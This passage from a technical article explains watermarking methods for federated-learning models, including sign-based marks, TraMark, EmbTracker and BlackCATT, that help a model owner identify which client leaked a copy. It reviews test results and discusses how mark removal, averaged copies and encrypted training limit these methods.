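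The mark consists of the signs of chosen weights, and each client has its own region of the model to mark. Suppose a weight is 0.03 and the new mark requires it to be negative. At a marking strength of 0.5, the client subtracts twice that amount and sends −0.97. If four other clients leave the weight at 0.03, the average is −0.17, which is negative as required. At a strength of 0.1, the average would be only −0.01, and a slightly larger starting weight would have stayed positive. In tests, detection was perfect at strengths from 0.5 to 20 but not at 0.1.

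The tests used three image datasets, three types of network and ten clients, five of which trained in each cycle. When the mark changed every round, the owner read about 99% of it correctly, and longer cycles raised this to nearly 100%. An unmarked model would match about half of the signs by chance. Setting the smallest half of the weights to zero reduced the match by at most five percentage points, and 50 rounds of fine-tuning left it at 100%.

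These results show that the mark is durable, but Liang and Wang didn't test whether it identifies leakers. They calculate that the number of suspects after $n$ leaks is $K \times C^n$, where $K$ is the number of clients and $C$ is the share chosen per cycle. With ten clients and half chosen per cycle, the number falls below one after four leaks, when they consider the leaker caught.

The formula is too optimistic because the leaker is on every list, so only the nine innocent clients can be ruled out. Each list includes four of them. If the server chooses those four at random, an innocent client's chance of being on all four lists is $(4/9)^4$, or about one in 26. The probability that all nine have been cleared after four leaks is about 68%, and it takes six leaks to exceed 90%. The method also can't identify a thief who leaks only the finished model, if every client receives that model.

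### A different copy for each client

If the server can read the model, it can mark each client's copy differently, so one leaked copy may be enough to identify who leaked it. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) describes TraMark, a method that does this with triggers. Zhao and colleagues point out that TraMark needs at least as many possible answers as clients and that the server has to train every copy separately.

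EmbTracker marks each client's copy of a language model without separate training for each one. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. The server trains one special embedding that makes the model give a preset answer, and assigns it to a different word in each client's copy. When a suspect model appears, the server tries each client's word to see which one triggers that answer. The usual ways of fine-tuning with adapters don't change the embeddings, so the mark survives the clients' training. The server also reinforces the mark after each round.

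Zhao and colleagues tested the method with ten clients on 11 datasets, using models with up to about seven billion weights. In the main comparison, the right client's word produced the preset answer at least 95% of the time on every dataset. In tests of other clients' words, the rate was below 10%. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed within one or two points of the accuracy from ordinary training. After further fine-tuning by a thief, the preset answer still appeared at least about 90% of the time in almost all cases. The mark also remained after up to 30% of the weights were removed, and removing more made the model worse than it had been before training.

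A client that understands the method may be able to remove the mark much more easily. If the base model is public, as it was in these tests, the client can compare the embeddings in its copy with the public ones, find the few that differ and restore them. If the base model is secret, two clients can compare their copies, though Zhao and colleagues assume that clients don't collude. They tested a thief who understood the general method and added a second mark, but not one who compared embeddings.

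### Clients that combine their copies

Two clients can also try to remove their marks by averaging their copies of the model, which takes no data and almost no computation. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging destroyed most of the trigger behaviour in an image classifier but barely affected its accuracy. A single thief could do this by joining the federation under two names.

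BlackCATT is designed to survive such averaging. All the copies share 250 trigger images, but each client's copy has its own secret list of preset answers to them. During training, the server averages pairs of copies and adjusts them so that the averaged model still gives a preset answer from one of the two. It also keeps altering the trigger images to make the copies easier to tell apart.

To find the leaker, the server scores each client by comparing its preset answers with the suspect model's answers to the triggers. If each client had probability $p$ of being assigned the answer the model gives, clients with that answer gain $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ points, and the others lose $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A match therefore adds more points when the answer is rarer. When $p$ is 0.1, a match adds three points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. Over many triggers, an innocent client's score averages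 zero, while a leaker's keeps rising. The server accuses any client whose score passes a threshold.

The tests used 20 clients. The table shows how often the server failed to accuse anyone after several clients had averaged their copies.

| Data | Round when clients took the copies | Accuracy | Missed, two clients, final triggers | Missed, two clients, triggers from that round | Missed, five clients, triggers from that round |
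|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 8% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

BlackCATT reliably caught two clients who waited until the end of training. But clients who took their copies at round 250 had a good chance of escaping, and their copies were only about one point less accurate. Keeping the old triggers helps, although the owner may not know which round a leaked model came from.

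The experiments produced no false accusations when the threshold was set to allow one in a million. When the limit was raised to 10%, the server accused an innocent client after at most 4.2% of leaks, and accused a client over an unrelated model 8.4% of the time.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested only image classifiers, with data divided evenly among the clients. Their method also depends on a fully trusted server that can read every copy. Such a server could leak one client's copy and blame that client, and the mark would support the accusation.

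### Evidence after a leak

A mark is useful only if the owner finds the stolen copy and can act on it, for example by excluding the leaker from later rounds or enforcing a contract. It doesn't prevent copying or recover the model. If a hospital quietly keeps using the model on its own computers, the owner can't query it to check for the mark. A thief who trains an imitation on the model's answers may also avoid the mark, because ordinary questions don't contain the triggers.

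Encrypted training can prevent a client from having a readable copy to leak, but if that protection fails, it provides no evidence of who leaked the model. If all the key holders collude to decrypt the weights, they all get the same model, and nothing in it shows which of them passed it on. An owner that decrypts the finished model for its customers can train under encryption and then put a different mark in each copy it hands out, so that a leaked copy can be traced.
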